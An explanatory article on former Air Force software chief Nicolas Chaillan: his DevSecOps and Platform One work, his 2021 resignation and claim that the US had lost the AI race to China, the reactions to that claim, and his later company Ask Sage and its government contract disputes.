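# Nicolas Chaillan's claim that the US has lost the AI race to China

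## Chaillan's Pentagon work and his resignation, 2018 to September 2021

Nicolas Chaillan, a French-born American software entrepreneur, became the first chief software officer of the US Air Force in May 2019 and announced his resignation in September 2021. He is best known for telling the Financial Times in October 2021 that the United States had "no competing fighting chance" against China in artificial intelligence (AI), a statement he soon qualified. There is no agreed definition of winning the AI race between the two countries. People judge it by whose laboratories have the best models, who has the most computing power, or how quickly each military puts the technology to use. Chaillan's government work concerned military use, mostly the ordinary software processes it depends on.

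### Career and appointment

Chaillan comes from Marseille. According to Business Chief's profile *Nicolas Chaillan*, he started his first company at 16 and founded 12 over the next 20 years. He told The CEO Magazine that terrorist attacks in Paris had made him want to "make a difference", and that he applied to the US Department of Homeland Security a month after receiving American citizenship. He joined the department in 2016 as chief architect and also advised it on cybersecurity. He moved to the security company Qualys in March 2018 (Edwards, 2018) but stayed only a few months.

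The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) hired Chaillan in August 2018. He joined as a "highly qualified expert", a contract category that lets the government hire outsiders quickly, according to FedScoop's *Air Force software chief Nic Chaillan resigns*. He worked first on cloud security and then on DevSecOps, a way of building software that combines development, security checks and operation so that small updates ship often. He kept the DevSecOps role when he moved to the Air Force.

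By 2019 the Air Force had several in-house coding teams, known as software factories, including Kessel Run and Kobayashi Maru. Chaillan's job was to support them all and pass technical lessons between them. Brig. Gen. Michael Schmidt, who ran a group of Air Force programs, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in June 2019 that Chaillan called program managers almost daily. On one project, the planned "minimum viable product", the smallest version that does useful work, had grown until it was almost unobtainable. Chaillan worked through it with the team using what Schmidt described as a thousand sticky notes on a wall. Schmidt thought hiring him was among the best moves the Air Force had made.

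The problem predated Chaillan's appointment, and others had described it in much the same terms. In May 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Department of Defense, published a study of Pentagon software. In the first chapter, *Who Cares*, the board argued that the Pentagon bought software as if it were hardware and took years to deliver it. The board also pointed to heavy Chinese investment in AI and warned that the United States could lose its advantage in defense technology "within a decade or much sooner" if its rivals wrote and updated software faster.

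### One update, two ways of approving it

A Pentagon system needs a formal security approval, called an authority to operate, before anyone may run it. In the traditional process, as Chaillan described it in a slide presentation, *DoD Enterprise DevSecOps Initiative & Platform One*, developers build and test the system, assessors check its security controls, and an official authorizes it before it goes into operation. The approval covers the system as it was at that point, so new code, such as a fix for a security flaw in a flight-planning program, may need approval again. Chaillan told Nextgov, in *Pentagon's Enterprise DevSecOps Initiative Presents an Ambitious Model for the Future* (2020), that teams waited 12 to 18 months to use software under this system. FedScoop said only that the wait was usually months.

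Under DevSecOps, the flight-planning program runs in containers, small packages that hold code and the settings and tools it needs. Where possible, the developers start with containers from Iron Bank, the Pentagon's central repository. The Department of Defense's *DoD Enterprise DevSecOps Reference Design* (2021), which Chaillan approved, describes these containers as "hardened", meaning that specialists have configured them to the department's security rules, scanned them for known flaws and signed them digitally so that each program doesn't have to repeat the work.

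The programmer submits the fix to a shared code repository, and an automated pipeline builds and tests the new version. Some tests check that the parts still work together, and others look for security weaknesses in the code, both as written and while it runs. The team must also supply a bill of materials, which lists everything in the software and where it came from. If the tests find a risk above a threshold the authorizing official set in advance, the pipeline alerts a security manager, an assessor or the official, and the problem is added to the team's list of work. Otherwise, the new version is authorized immediately. Kubernetes, an open-source program that runs and restarts containers, can then replace the old container with the new one without taking the system down. A second container, called a "sidecar", runs alongside it, logging its activity and monitoring it for suspicious behavior.

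This is a continuous authority to operate. The official approves the platform, the process and the team instead of each release. In exchange, the team accepts constant monitoring by Platform One, the Air Force group that runs the shared tools and can read all the logs. The arrangement also depends heavily on the tests and the threshold, because no one has to review a change that passes.

In the slides Chaillan set out the gains he was aiming for:

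| Measure | Traditional development, industry average | Target under continuous authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Time between deployments | 30–180 days | Several deployments a day |
| Time from a change to its deployment | 30–180 days | Less than a day |
| Time to restore service after a failure | 7–30 days | Less than an hour |
| Share of changes that fail | 46–60% | 0–15% |

He took these numbers from a 2019 survey of the software industry. They show what good commercial teams achieved and do not measure Pentagon programs before and after the change.

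### What Platform One delivered

Small teams could join a shared Platform One environment nicknamed "Party Bus" and use the tools already there. Large programs could have their own enclave, a "Big Bang", which Platform One would set up and adapt to their needs. In mid-2020 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, made the Air Force the lead for this service across the department. Chaillan told Nextgov that all the largest programs had signed up by then, including the F-35 fighter and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's AI office at the time. He said they would probably need a few years to switch over completely.

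Most of the figures for time saved are Chaillan's own. He gave two of them in *With Kubernetes, the U.S. Department of Defense is enabling DevSecOps on F-16s* (2020), a case study by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the industry body that oversees Kubernetes and had a strong interest in a success story. He said that releases which used to take three to eight months now took a week, and that 37 programs would together save more than 100 years of planned time. The 100-year figure was a forecast ("we're thinking"), and he did not show how he arrived at it. He also told Nextgov that his team could fix a flaw in a shared container across the whole department within four hours, a job that could otherwise take years.

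Iron Bank, the central store, held just over 170 containers in January 2020, according to Route Fifty's *Why the Air Force put Kubernetes in an F-16* (2020). The reference design gave a figure of more than 300 "artifacts" in March 2021, and The Stack (2021) reported that Chaillan was claiming more than 800 containers by that September. The units may not match exactly, but the store clearly grew fast. It is harder to tell how many programs used each container and what difference it made to them.

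The best-known demonstration took place on an F-16 in the autumn of 2019. Chaillan challenged a software team at Hill Air Force Base in Utah to run Kubernetes on the jet's existing computers. The hardware was old and had no internet connection, so the team had to bring all the supporting software with them. Chaillan said the hardest part was getting the whole system to start within two minutes, because the jet's computers must recover that fast if something fails in the air. After 45 days the team had three clusters running and showed five or six small programs working on the jet to Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief. Chaillan told CNCF that he had picked a fighter because weapons get the attention of generals, and that attention usually leads to funding. The test showed that modern software could run on an old aircraft, but it did not put that software into use across a fleet.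 His office later took part in an over-the-air software update to a U-2 spy plane during a flight.

Evidence from outside the program suggests that the department as a whole changed much less. Most of it was not using Chaillan's approach, even though that approach worked. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in September 2021 that the Pentagon had long struggled with software development. The Pentagon had created a faster route for buying software in January 2020 but had not yet collected the data it needed to oversee programs using it. In a later assessment, covered in FedScoop's *DOD still lags in delivering software for weapons systems*, GAO found that most of the weapons programs it surveyed delivered new software much more slowly than industry, sometimes taking more than a year.

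### The resignation letter

Chaillan posted his resignation on LinkedIn on 2 September 2021, and the Air Force accepted it the same day, according to Defense One's *US Air Force's First Software Chief Steps Down*. His planned last day was 2 October, according to FCW's *Air Force chief software officer to resign*. Some later accounts have the wrong date, including Fox News' *Pentagon official resigns in protest over US lagging behind China* (2021), which dated the letter to 7 September. Chaillan cited family reasons, but most of the letter was about how the Pentagon runs its information technology.

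He complained first about the lack of money and staff positions, which he was tired of asking for. He wrote that his office had "no billet and no funding, this year and the next" (a billet is an approved staff position). He had to pay for work "out-of-hide", which in Pentagon usage means from budgets meant for something else. Platform One had about 200 people by then, most of them contractors, but his own office had no permanent place in the budget.

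Chaillan also asked the Pentagon to stop putting majors and lieutenant colonels with no experience in the field in charge of cloud computing, login systems and network security serving one to four million users. He argued that nobody would put a pilot in a cockpit without extensive training. He later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that managers who lack the technical basics leave the key decisions to contractors, who do not always put the taxpayer first.

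His angriest words were about DevSecOps. He wrote that leaders had "repeatedly refused" to make it compulsory, even for new custom software, and called this "borderline criminal" because it wasted money, left security holes and delayed tools that troops might need overnight. The Defense Innovation Board had also wanted the Pentagon to adopt DevSecOps, but it treated software that controls engines or flight separately, because such software needs long formal testing before it is used on a working aircraft. A rule for all custom software would have had to account for that testing, though this is a weaker objection to a rule for office systems and planning tools.

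Chaillan said one of his main reasons for leaving was the lack of funding for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services through shared data. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, had asked him to act as the project's software chief and produce a first usable version within four months. He planned the work around requests from the combatant commands, which direct military operations, and had just begun when the Joint Staff told him that the 2022 budget did not include the $20 million for it. Chaillan called the sum "a rounding error for the Department", MeriTalk's Lamar Johnson reported. This account comes only from Chaillan, and the Air Force declined to comment on the letter when C4ISRNET asked.

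He also objected to duplication. The Pentagon employed 100,000 software developers, he wrote, and had "almost no shared repositories", because each service built its own systems and senior officials protected their territory. He accepted some blame for failing to persuade teams to merge their work. He also said he had told his superiors that he could fix the department's IT in six months if they gave him the authority, in a passage that The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race* reproduced. That estimate is hard to reconcile with his remark later in September that even skilled people struggle with Pentagon IT because of the organization's size and complexity.

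Very little of this concerned AI or China. Among his achievements, he credited his team with bringing machine learning "to the jets to co-pilot the jets alongside our Air Force pilots". He wrote that in 20 years American children would have no chance of competing with China, given its larger population, unless the United States became "smarter, more efficient" and quicker to innovate. He also wrote that adversaries had "moved further ahead" while the Pentagon wasted time in bureaucracy. In the passages that reporters quoted, he did not compare the two countries' AI research, companies or weapons.

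When Chaillan turned to the AI race a month later, his first-hand knowledge was of how slowly the Pentagon approved, paid for and staffed software. That experience is relevant to AI because a model that identifies targets or plans supply routes is also software, and a military that needs a year to approve an update will be using a year-old model. It is much less relevant to whether American laboratories were ahead of Chinese ones, since comparing them was never part of his job. He did have access to secret information, and he told The Washington Times (2021) in October that critics in the technology industry "don't see the classified stuff we see", but outsiders cannot judge how much that should count.

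### The response

The Air Force took the letter seriously despite its tone. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall told reporters on 20 September that he had spoken to Chaillan, who had raised many of the same points while in the job, and that he thought the service was dealing with some of them. The next day Darlene Costello, the acting acquisition chief, said the Air Force was reviewing whether officers without technical skills should keep running advanced technology programs, but that it did not have "an infinite amount of talent" to replace them.

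Lt. Gen. Duke Richardson, the Air Force's most senior military acquisition officer, disagreed with the criticism. He told the same group of reporters that the people on these projects were "pretty darn astute", and doubted that Chaillan had recommended anything the service did not already know about. When Air & Space Forces Magazine told Chaillan of Costello's comments, he replied that officials were "saying the right things" and that time would tell.

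Kendall also met Chaillan, who said afterwards that he had agreed to serve as an unpaid consultant. An Air Force spokesperson was more cautious, telling The Washington Times (2021) that the two men had discussed Chaillan's recommendations and "left open the potential" for further talks.

The letter came up in Congress on 5 October, when the Senate Armed Services Committee questioned Andrew Hunter, the White House's nominee to run Air Force acquisition. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the senior Republican on the cybersecurity subcommittee, said that the resignation had "highlighted a growing concern and frustration" over the lack of investment in joint command and control. He considered the difficulty of recruiting and keeping talented people more important, and asked Hunter how he would cut the red tape (Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, 2021). Hunter replied that a buying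 system designed for industrial products "really struggle[s]" with software, and promised to make better methods and a better-trained workforce top priorities. Neither man mentioned artificial intelligence in the exchange. In written answers reported in Defense One's *Software reform tops Air Force acquisition nom's priorities* (2021), Hunter moved closer to Chaillan's position, saying he wanted to make DevSecOps a permanent part of how the Air Force works and to upgrade software "in weeks and months, not years".

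## The October 2021 claim, the correction and the reactions

Chaillan's first interview after leaving the Pentagon was with Katrina Manson of the Financial Times, which published it on 10 October 2021 under the headline "US has already lost AI fight to China, says ex-Pentagon software chief". His resignation letter five weeks earlier had mostly been about how the Pentagon runs its IT. In the interview, he cited many of the same failings as reasons China would beat the United States.

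### The interview

Chaillan told Manson that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years". Breaking Defense's *'Absolutely Not True'* and many other reports quoted him as saying immediately afterwards that it was "already a done deal" and "already over in my opinion". He said China would come to control everything from media narratives to geopolitics. Whether that took a war was "kind of anecdotal", according to the Reuters-based account in the Taipei Times. He apparently meant that China could become dominant through technology alone.

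He also said cyber defenses in some government departments were at "kindergarten level". This was the easiest of his claims to support. Gizmodo, though skeptical about an AI arms race, agreed with him on this and cited the SolarWinds breach, in which foreign hackers got into many federal agencies.

Some outlets, including DW in *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021), called Chaillan the Pentagon's first software chief. He had held that post only in the Air Force, and the broader title made his opinion sound more like an official assessment.

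The central statement is ambiguous. "In 15 to 20 years" forecasts a defeat between 2036 and 2041, while "already over" means the defeat had happened by 2021. The most natural reading is probably that the contest would end around 2040 but its result was already certain, which would leave the United States no way to recover. This claim is very hard to test because nobody can check the result before 2036 and Chaillan did not define winning. He moved between AI, cyber capabilities and world influence as if a lead in one meant a lead in the others.

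### The correction

Chaillan posted a clarification on LinkedIn the same day. The Western Journal's *US Cybersecurity Official Resigns* (2021) reproduced the 10 October tweet in which he shared it.

| | Financial Times interview | LinkedIn post |
|---|---|---|
| Result | "already a done deal" | "I never said we lost"; no chance of winning "if we don't wake up NOW" |
| Period | "15 to 20 years" | "15 years" |
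| Position in 2021 | China has won and is heading for global dominance (as reported) | China is "leading in AI and Cyber NOW" |

The important change was the "if", which turned a certain defeat into one the United States could still avoid by acting quickly. Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* took the post to mean that the newspaper had misquoted him, but he did not dispute any particular words in the passages of the post that it printed. The word "lost" was in the newspaper's headline and not in the remarks it quoted, so he was right in a narrow sense, although "already over" means much the same thing.

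In the post he still insisted that China was ahead, and he rejected reports that put a Chinese lead ten years away. He was less clear when he spoke to The Washington Times (2021) for an article published the next day. "We have not lost the war", he said, but even in areas where the United States used to lead, the Chinese were "slowly but surely" catching up. That suggests China was still behind in some of those areas.

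### The commission's warning

In the post, Chaillan complained about 750-page government-funded reports that "always tell us we have more time than we have". He was almost certainly referring to the 752-page final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), published in March 2021. Congress had set up the commission, whose 15 members came from technology, business, universities and national security.

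The NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", but the commission's judgment of China was more careful than Chaillan's. The commissioners wrote that China had "the might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". They described China as already a peer in many areas and a leader in some applications.

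The War Zone wrote that Chaillan's conclusions broadly echoed the commission's. Both saw the trend as favoring China and thought the United States needed to hurry, but they disagreed about the position in 2021, when the commission thought the United States was still ahead overall. According to Tech Wire Asia (2021), a January comparison by the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, had similarly found that the United States had a substantial lead and that China was closing the gap rapidly. Chaillan did not offer competing measurements in the post or in the quoted parts of his interviews.

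### The argument

This is the most persuasive version of Chaillan's case, pieced together from the interview, the post and his comments to The Washington Times. China has over four times as many people as the United States, so in the long run it will have more engineers and more data. The United States can make up for that only by being quicker and smarter. But its military is slow, and its best AI is in private companies that, unlike Chinese companies, can refuse to work with the military. Debates about ethics then delay the work that does go ahead. Each year of delay lets China use newer technology against older American systems, so in another decade it would be too late to act.

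Population is the weakest part of Chaillan's case. He wrote, "We are competing against 1.5B folks here", rounding up from about 1.4 billion. A larger population does help with some things, and Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, accepted that China had a massive advantage in data on its own citizens. Government Executive's *Pentagon AI Chief Responds to USAF Software Leader Who Quit in Frustration* (2021) reported that he denied this gave China an advantage on the battlefield. Data on shoppers and pedestrians is useful for surveillance but doesn't help much in training a model to recognize a submarine.

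China's research record also shows that population alone does not decide who leads in AI. Its share of the world's AI papers rose from 4.26% in 1997 to 27.68% in 2017, more than any other country's, according to academics cited by Verdict, a technology news site. China already had over a billion people in 1997, so the growth must have come mainly from other things, such as money and education. American laboratories can also recruit from abroad, so the US population is a poor guide to the talent available to them.

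Chaillan's criticism of bureaucracy was better founded, because he knew it at first hand. He told The Washington Times that SpaceX could update its software in a day, while the government would take one to five years. People who rejected his conclusion often agreed with him about this. Groen said the Pentagon needed a cultural change, though he argued that a shared environment for building and testing AI would now speed things up. In *Eye to eye in AI*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Nurkin and Konaev (2022) rejected Chaillan's "fatalist perspective" but blamed bureaucracy, outdated contracting and a fear of risk for slowing the military's use of AI.

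Chaillan had much less to say about how quickly the Chinese military adopts software than about how quickly the Pentagon does. Nurkin and Konaev cited a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which examined 343 Chinese military contracts and estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They thought this roughly matched US military spending on AI. If so, China was not winning by outspending the Pentagon, and speed would matter more. That helps Chaillan's argument, but he would still have needed to show that the Chinese military was faster.

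### Google and Project Maven

Google was Chaillan's main example of an unwilling company. It had worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, according to SiliconANGLE (2021), and some resigned. Google decided in 2018 to end its involvement.

This was a real refusal by one of the world's leading AI companies, and Chaillan was right to treat it as a problem. He told The Washington Times it would be "scary" if all American advances came from private companies that chose to work with China and not with their own government. He said many technology workers "despise the U.S. military" but did not object when their employers did business in China.

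The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, though losing the company may have delayed the program. Manson, who later wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China that it had grown into the Maven Smart System, which all US military commands now use.

Google's position was also changing. In early November 2021, less than a month after the interview, the head of its cloud business, Thomas Kurian, reportedly met the Air Force chief of staff and other Pentagon officials to argue for a part in the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a large cloud-computing contract. Carpenter (2021), in *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts—again*, noted that Google had abandoned an earlier attempt at such work three years before. Kurian wrote on 11 November that the Pentagon had not yet invited the company to bid. Nextgov's *Google wants a place on the next big DOD cloud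 contract* (2021) reported that he wanted Google considered alongside Microsoft and Amazon.

Chaillan's description was therefore fair for 2018 but was becoming outdated when he gave it. He still had a point about AI in weapons, because the new contract was for cloud computing, and Google could want it and still refuse to help choose targets. Kurian told staff that Google should serve the government where the work met the company's principles, according to TechRadar's *Google's military cloud deal is still ruffling feathers internally*.

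The comparison with China is also weak because ordering companies to help gives a government access to whatever they have made but doesn't improve their products. The academics cited by Verdict found weak links between Chinese companies and the universities that did most of the country's AI research. They also found that business uncertainty pushed entrepreneurs toward applied work that would pay quickly. Verdict's reporter thought that Beijing's crackdown on its technology companies had made this worse.

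### Ethics as a brake

Chaillan said Chinese companies were making "massive investment" in AI without regard to ethics, while Americans held long debates. He said in The Washington Times that the country should not wait for more studies ordered by Congress or "spend 50 to 60% of the AI funding we get" on ethics.

Chaillan did not say which budget this figure referred to, what he counted as ethics or how he had arrived at the share. The wording also leaves it unclear whether the Pentagon was already spending that much or Congress was asking it to. The coverage gave no public budget figure alongside the claim, and his critics did not produce one that disproved it. The share is surprisingly high and is best treated as an unsupported estimate.

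The definition matters because much of what the Pentagon called responsible AI was ordinary engineering. Nurkin and Konaev noted that AI systems which work well in training can fail when conditions change, and that small alterations to their data can make them malfunction. A commander would want tests for those faults even if nobody had a moral objection to the weapon. If Chaillan's 50 to 60% included such testing, cutting it would have sped up releases but made the systems less reliable. His own DevSecOps pipeline depended on automatic tests for the same reason.

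Pentagon leaders defended the military's attention to AI ethics on principle. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had said in July that the United States would not "cut corners on safety, security, or ethics" in pursuing AI. His deputy, Kathleen Hicks, thought the military's ethical standards were ahead of industry's, Magnuson reported in National Defense magazine. Duncan Jones, head of cybersecurity at the company Cambridge Quantum, told Verdict that each society chooses its own balance and that there is "no right or wrong amount of ethical considerations". His argument is a reason to accept some delay, but he did not show that the delay was small.

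Verdict reported that month that China had issued AI ethics guidelines covering privacy and users' control over their own choices. Published guidelines are weak evidence of what an army does in secret, but they show that the phrase "without regard to ethics" is too sweeping.

### How officials responded

The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, said Chaillan was "entitled to his views" and that there was still a lot of work to do, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon not conceding AI and cyber dominance to China*. Groen was more direct, saying that nobody could match the US military in the amount of "tactical innovation" it was doing with AI, though he gave no figures.

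At the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army that week, Raj Iyer, the Army's chief information officer, told Breaking Defense that Chaillan's claim was "absolutely not true". Iyer argued that the Pentagon worked closely with industry and shared intelligence with allies, while the Chinese were "operating in a vacuum" and relied on cyberattacks to find out what Americans had. He accepted that China was very good at using AI to control its people, but said that across the government and its industrial partners, "we have the best AI technology".

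Iyer may well have been right about the technology, but his answer mostly missed Chaillan's complaint that the best American technology was in companies and did not reach the military quickly enough. The two men disagreed about how closely companies and the military worked together, and Iyer gave no examples to support his claim that the relationship was close.

Chaillan replied on LinkedIn, calling Iyer incompetent and accusing him of ending cooperation with the Air Force so that the Army could build its own cloud and DevSecOps tools, even though Platform One was "light years ahead". He also said it was a joke to pretend that Army systems had AI built in from the start, and concluded that Iyer "must resign". His complaint about duplication was serious, and he had also made it in his letter, but the argument had become a dispute between two armed services over software and gave readers no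 new information about China.

Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall took a friendlier approach. Chaillan told The Washington Times (2021) that by contacting him, Kendall showed he "really wants to make things happen", although the Air Force did not confirm the unpaid advisory role Chaillan described. Modern Diplomacy's *China beats the USA in Artificial Intelligence and international awards* (2021) overstated this by claiming that Kendall agreed China had won. But Kendall's comments on Chaillan's complaints, in Air Force Magazine's *Software Chief 'Dropped The Mic' as He Quit*, were about software and came three weeks before the interview.

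### Outside experts and the press

Michael Orme, a China specialist at the research company GlobalData, was one of the few named analysts to back the original claim. "The guy's right", he told Verdict. Orme dated China's AI push to March 2016, when a program made by Google's DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and shocked the Chinese leadership. Since then, he argued, China had caught up with the help of its surveillance data, a public that accepted less privacy, and a policy of making civilian companies serve the military. He also cited Wu Dao 2.0, a large AI model that a Beijing institute had recently unveiled. These are reasons to expect rapid progress, but they do not establish that China had passed the United States, and one impressive model is weak evidence about either country's military.

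Jones disagreed with Orme and thought it was far too early to name a winner because quantum computers would transform AI over the next decade. He worked for a quantum computing company, and his argument depended on an unproven technology.

Jim Waldo, a professor of computer science at Harvard, told The Washington Times that private companies paid for much of American innovation, so the idea of the military leading AI research was "sort of laughable". Slow Pentagon procurement could therefore hold back the armed forces without holding back American AI. Waldo still wanted the military to use the technology more and the government to pay for more open development. "We haven't lost yet", he wrote, but the country could lose if it did not invest. Except on who was ahead in 2021, this is close to what Chaillan said in his correction.

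The harshest criticism came from The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning the AI race* (2021), which called the claim propaganda and accused Chaillan of using a racist "China Bogeyman" to frighten the public into supporting military spending. Its main evidence was that Google was worth over a trillion dollars, about 18 times as much as the Chinese search company Baidu, and that Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were each worth a trillion too.

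Market value is a poor measure of an AI race because it reflects the profits investors expect, and in 2021 Google's profits came mostly from advertising and Apple's from phones. Choosing Baidu also helped the article's case, since Tencent and Alibaba were worth several times as much. The article's point that Amazon was free to ignore the Pentagon tends to support Chaillan, who had complained about that freedom. The Next Web was more convincing when it pointed to the strength of American universities and the students they attract from around the world.

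The article also speculated, without evidence, that Chaillan wanted political office or a consulting job. His commercial interest was easier to establish. Verdict found that his LinkedIn profile listed him as founder and chief technology officer of Prevent Breach, a cybersecurity startup that sold to federal agencies and businesses. Such a company stood to gain if officials believed their defenses were at kindergarten level. This is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't fully explain his campaign, because he had been making the same complaints about Pentagon software while still in the job.

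### Congress and the afterlife of the headline

Chaillan told the Financial Times that he planned to testify to Congress in the coming weeks, and Christian also reported this plan in *Pentagon Tech Chief Quits in Frustration*. He told The Washington Times that he wanted part of any hearing to be unclassified so the public could hear it. He does not appear to have testified at a public hearing afterward, although a closed briefing might have left no public record. Meanwhile, the House had passed a defense bill that would require the Pentagon to review possible uses of AI and set performance goals within a year of the bill becoming law, the sort of further study he had been complaining about.

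The headline claim continued to circulate after the correction. In a May 2022 report, Nurkin and Konaev wrote that some defense leaders believed the United States had "already lost" the military-technological competition with China, citing the Financial Times article.

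## Ask Sage and Chaillan's later commentary on defense AI, 2021 to 2026

Chaillan kept giving interviews after his correction, but his argument narrowed. By late 2021 he accepted that American companies were at the forefront of AI technology, and he attributed China's lead to its military's use of whatever Chinese companies made. In 2023 he founded Ask Sage, a company that sells AI tools to the government, which gave him a financial stake in many of the decisions he criticized.

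### The late 2021 interviews

In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that China had tested nuclear-capable hypersonic missiles. Chaillan was "not surprised" and said the United States was "running out of time" in the AI race, according to Fox News' *Former Pentagon official 'not surprised' by Chinese launch*. He argued that the launch showed AI's importance because such missiles can change course and are hard to track, and that AI was probably the only way to defend against them. He gave no evidence that AI had played any part in the Chinese test, and a missile can maneuver with conventional guidance, though AI may well help defenders process radar data quickly enough.

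Chaillan's argument was stronger when he described the problem as one of adoption. He told Fox News that China makes its companies work with the military, and that the United States did not need to copy that. He wanted the government to classify less information so that technology executives could see the threat for themselves and choose to help.

He made the same case to Jan Jekielek in *US Has Fallen Behind in the Artificial Intelligence Race*, an interview for The Epoch Times' program American Thought Leaders. "I don't believe we've lost", he said, but "in 10 years, it will be too late to fix it". This was a deadline for acting, so it can fit with his October prediction of defeat in 15 years. It also gives his forecast an earlier date, 2031, although he did not say how anyone would know that the deadline had passed.

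Some of his examples were weak. He described a contest organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which an AI pilot beat a human pilot every time. The contest took place in a simulator and an American program won it, so it hardly suggests that China was ahead. He also said that "all the chips, everything we buy, is made in China", but most of the advanced chips that AI needs came from Taiwan.

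### How Ask Sage works

Ask Sage gives government staff access to many large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, through one interface. The Army's version offered models from OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral, plus several open-source ones, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*. Users can pick the model that suits a task, and the customer does not depend on one supplier.

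Secrecy is the harder problem. An agency could train a model on its secret files, but anyone who used the model might be able to extract their contents. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how Ask Sage and similar companies avoid this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks facts up instead of learning them.

Suppose an intelligence analyst who covers Iraq asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system first searches a private vector database that holds only documents she may see. The database indexes passages by meaning, so a search can find a relevant report even if its wording differs from her question. The system passes the best matches to a commercial model running on a secure server, and the model writes an answer from them. Many such systems then delete the question and the answer. If she asks for the names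 of American agents in China, the search finds nothing, and the model was never given the names either.

Secrecy therefore depends on ordinary access controls rather than on the model withholding information. The method can still fail if people don't put the right documents in the right library, or if the model misreads a passage that the search correctly found.

A government customer also needs proof that the service is secure. FedRAMP is the federal program that approves cloud services, and "High" is its top level. The Pentagon adds its own impact levels, of which level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data and level 6 covers data classified as Secret. Ask Sage (2025) announced that it held FedRAMP High, level 5, level 6 and Top Secret authorizations. These approvals were a large part of what the company sold, since a rival with equally good software could not handle the same data without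 them.

### The Space Force pause

Ask Sage had far less approval when its first public dispute with the Pentagon began. On 29 September 2023, Lisa Costa, the Space Force's chief technology and innovation officer, told staff to stop putting government data into web-based generative AI tools unless they had specific approval. She cited concerns about cybersecurity, data handling and procurement, and planned new guidance within 30 days.

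Chaillan called the pause "a very short-sighted decision", according to a Bloomberg article in Stars and Stripes (2023). He had already written to Costa and other senior officials, "Clearly, this is going to put us years behind China." He said the pause affected at least 500 Ask Sage users, and that more than 10,000 others in the Pentagon still had access, some of them paying the $30 monthly fee themselves. A Pentagon spokesperson could not verify the number of users.

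A temporary pause for 500 people seems unlikely to set the country back years. Chaillan also argued in his email that the Air Force had approved his service. But the Pentagon had said in July that its agencies could temporarily authorize Ask Sage only for unclassified information that they could release to the public. The company was still seeking permission to handle anything more sensitive, so Costa had a reasonable case for checking first.

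In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*, Chaillan made his better argument, that staff barred from a useful tool would turn to personal devices and accounts, which the security teams cannot see. He also wondered whether the Pentagon was planning to build its own AI tools at great expense. Within a few years the Air Force had built a chatbot called NIPRGPT for unclassified work.

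### Contracts and user numbers

Ask Sage's breakthrough came in May 2025, when the Army launched its Enterprise LLM Workspace on the company's platform. The contract had a five-year ordering period and a ceiling of $49 million, which limits what the Army may spend but doesn't commit it to spending that much. Federal Compass, a site that tracks government contracts, lists $17.9 million in commitments and a higher ceiling of $151 million for what appears to be the same contract.

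In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office added $10 million to extend the service to the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025). The office was satisfied enough with a month-old Army tool to pay for its wider use, which is better evidence of demand than the company's own publicity.

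Ask Sage's figures are impressive but hard to check. The company counted 15,000 government teams as customers in June 2025. It also said that the Army had used its platform to reclassify 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week, saving more than 50,000 hours of work. A saving of about ten minutes per description is believable, but Ask Sage did not say how many descriptions the AI got wrong. In the same announcement, Chaillan claimed that the platform made teams up to 35 times faster, without explaining how this was measured.

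One use of Ask Sage related to Chaillan's earlier complaint about security approvals. According to the company, the tool cut 95% of the time and cost of producing the documents for an authority to operate. Officials would still have to assess the system.

### Buying and building

In 2025, Chaillan mainly argued that the government should buy commercial AI products and stop making its own. He made this case in an opinion article, Nextgov's *AI.gov* (2025), about a planned government site that would offer staff a chatbot and a connection to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He said that agencies usually build worse software at higher cost, that poor tools drive staff to unauthorized ones, and that companies would stop paying for security approvals if the government then competed with them. He wrote that winning against China required working "in partnership with industry". The author's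 note identified him as the founder of Ask Sage, which sold a service much like the one the government was planning.

Two months later he objected to commercial purchases. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, had agreed to offer agencies ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for $1 a year each. Ask Sage filed formal protests on 15 August, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). Ask Sage argued that the products lacked FedRAMP approval and could not lawfully handle sensitive data, that agencies would pay normal prices for the secure versions, and that nobody knew what the services would cost after the first year. The company soon challenged a similar deal for Google's Gemini at 47 cents, according to the same outlet's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025).

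The security complaint was partly justified, since OpenAI was not yet on the list of FedRAMP services. The worry about lock-in was also fair, because a supplier can afford to lose money for a year if its customers then find it hard to leave. But Ask Sage, a small company that charges for access to these models, had an obvious reason to fear a nearly free alternative.

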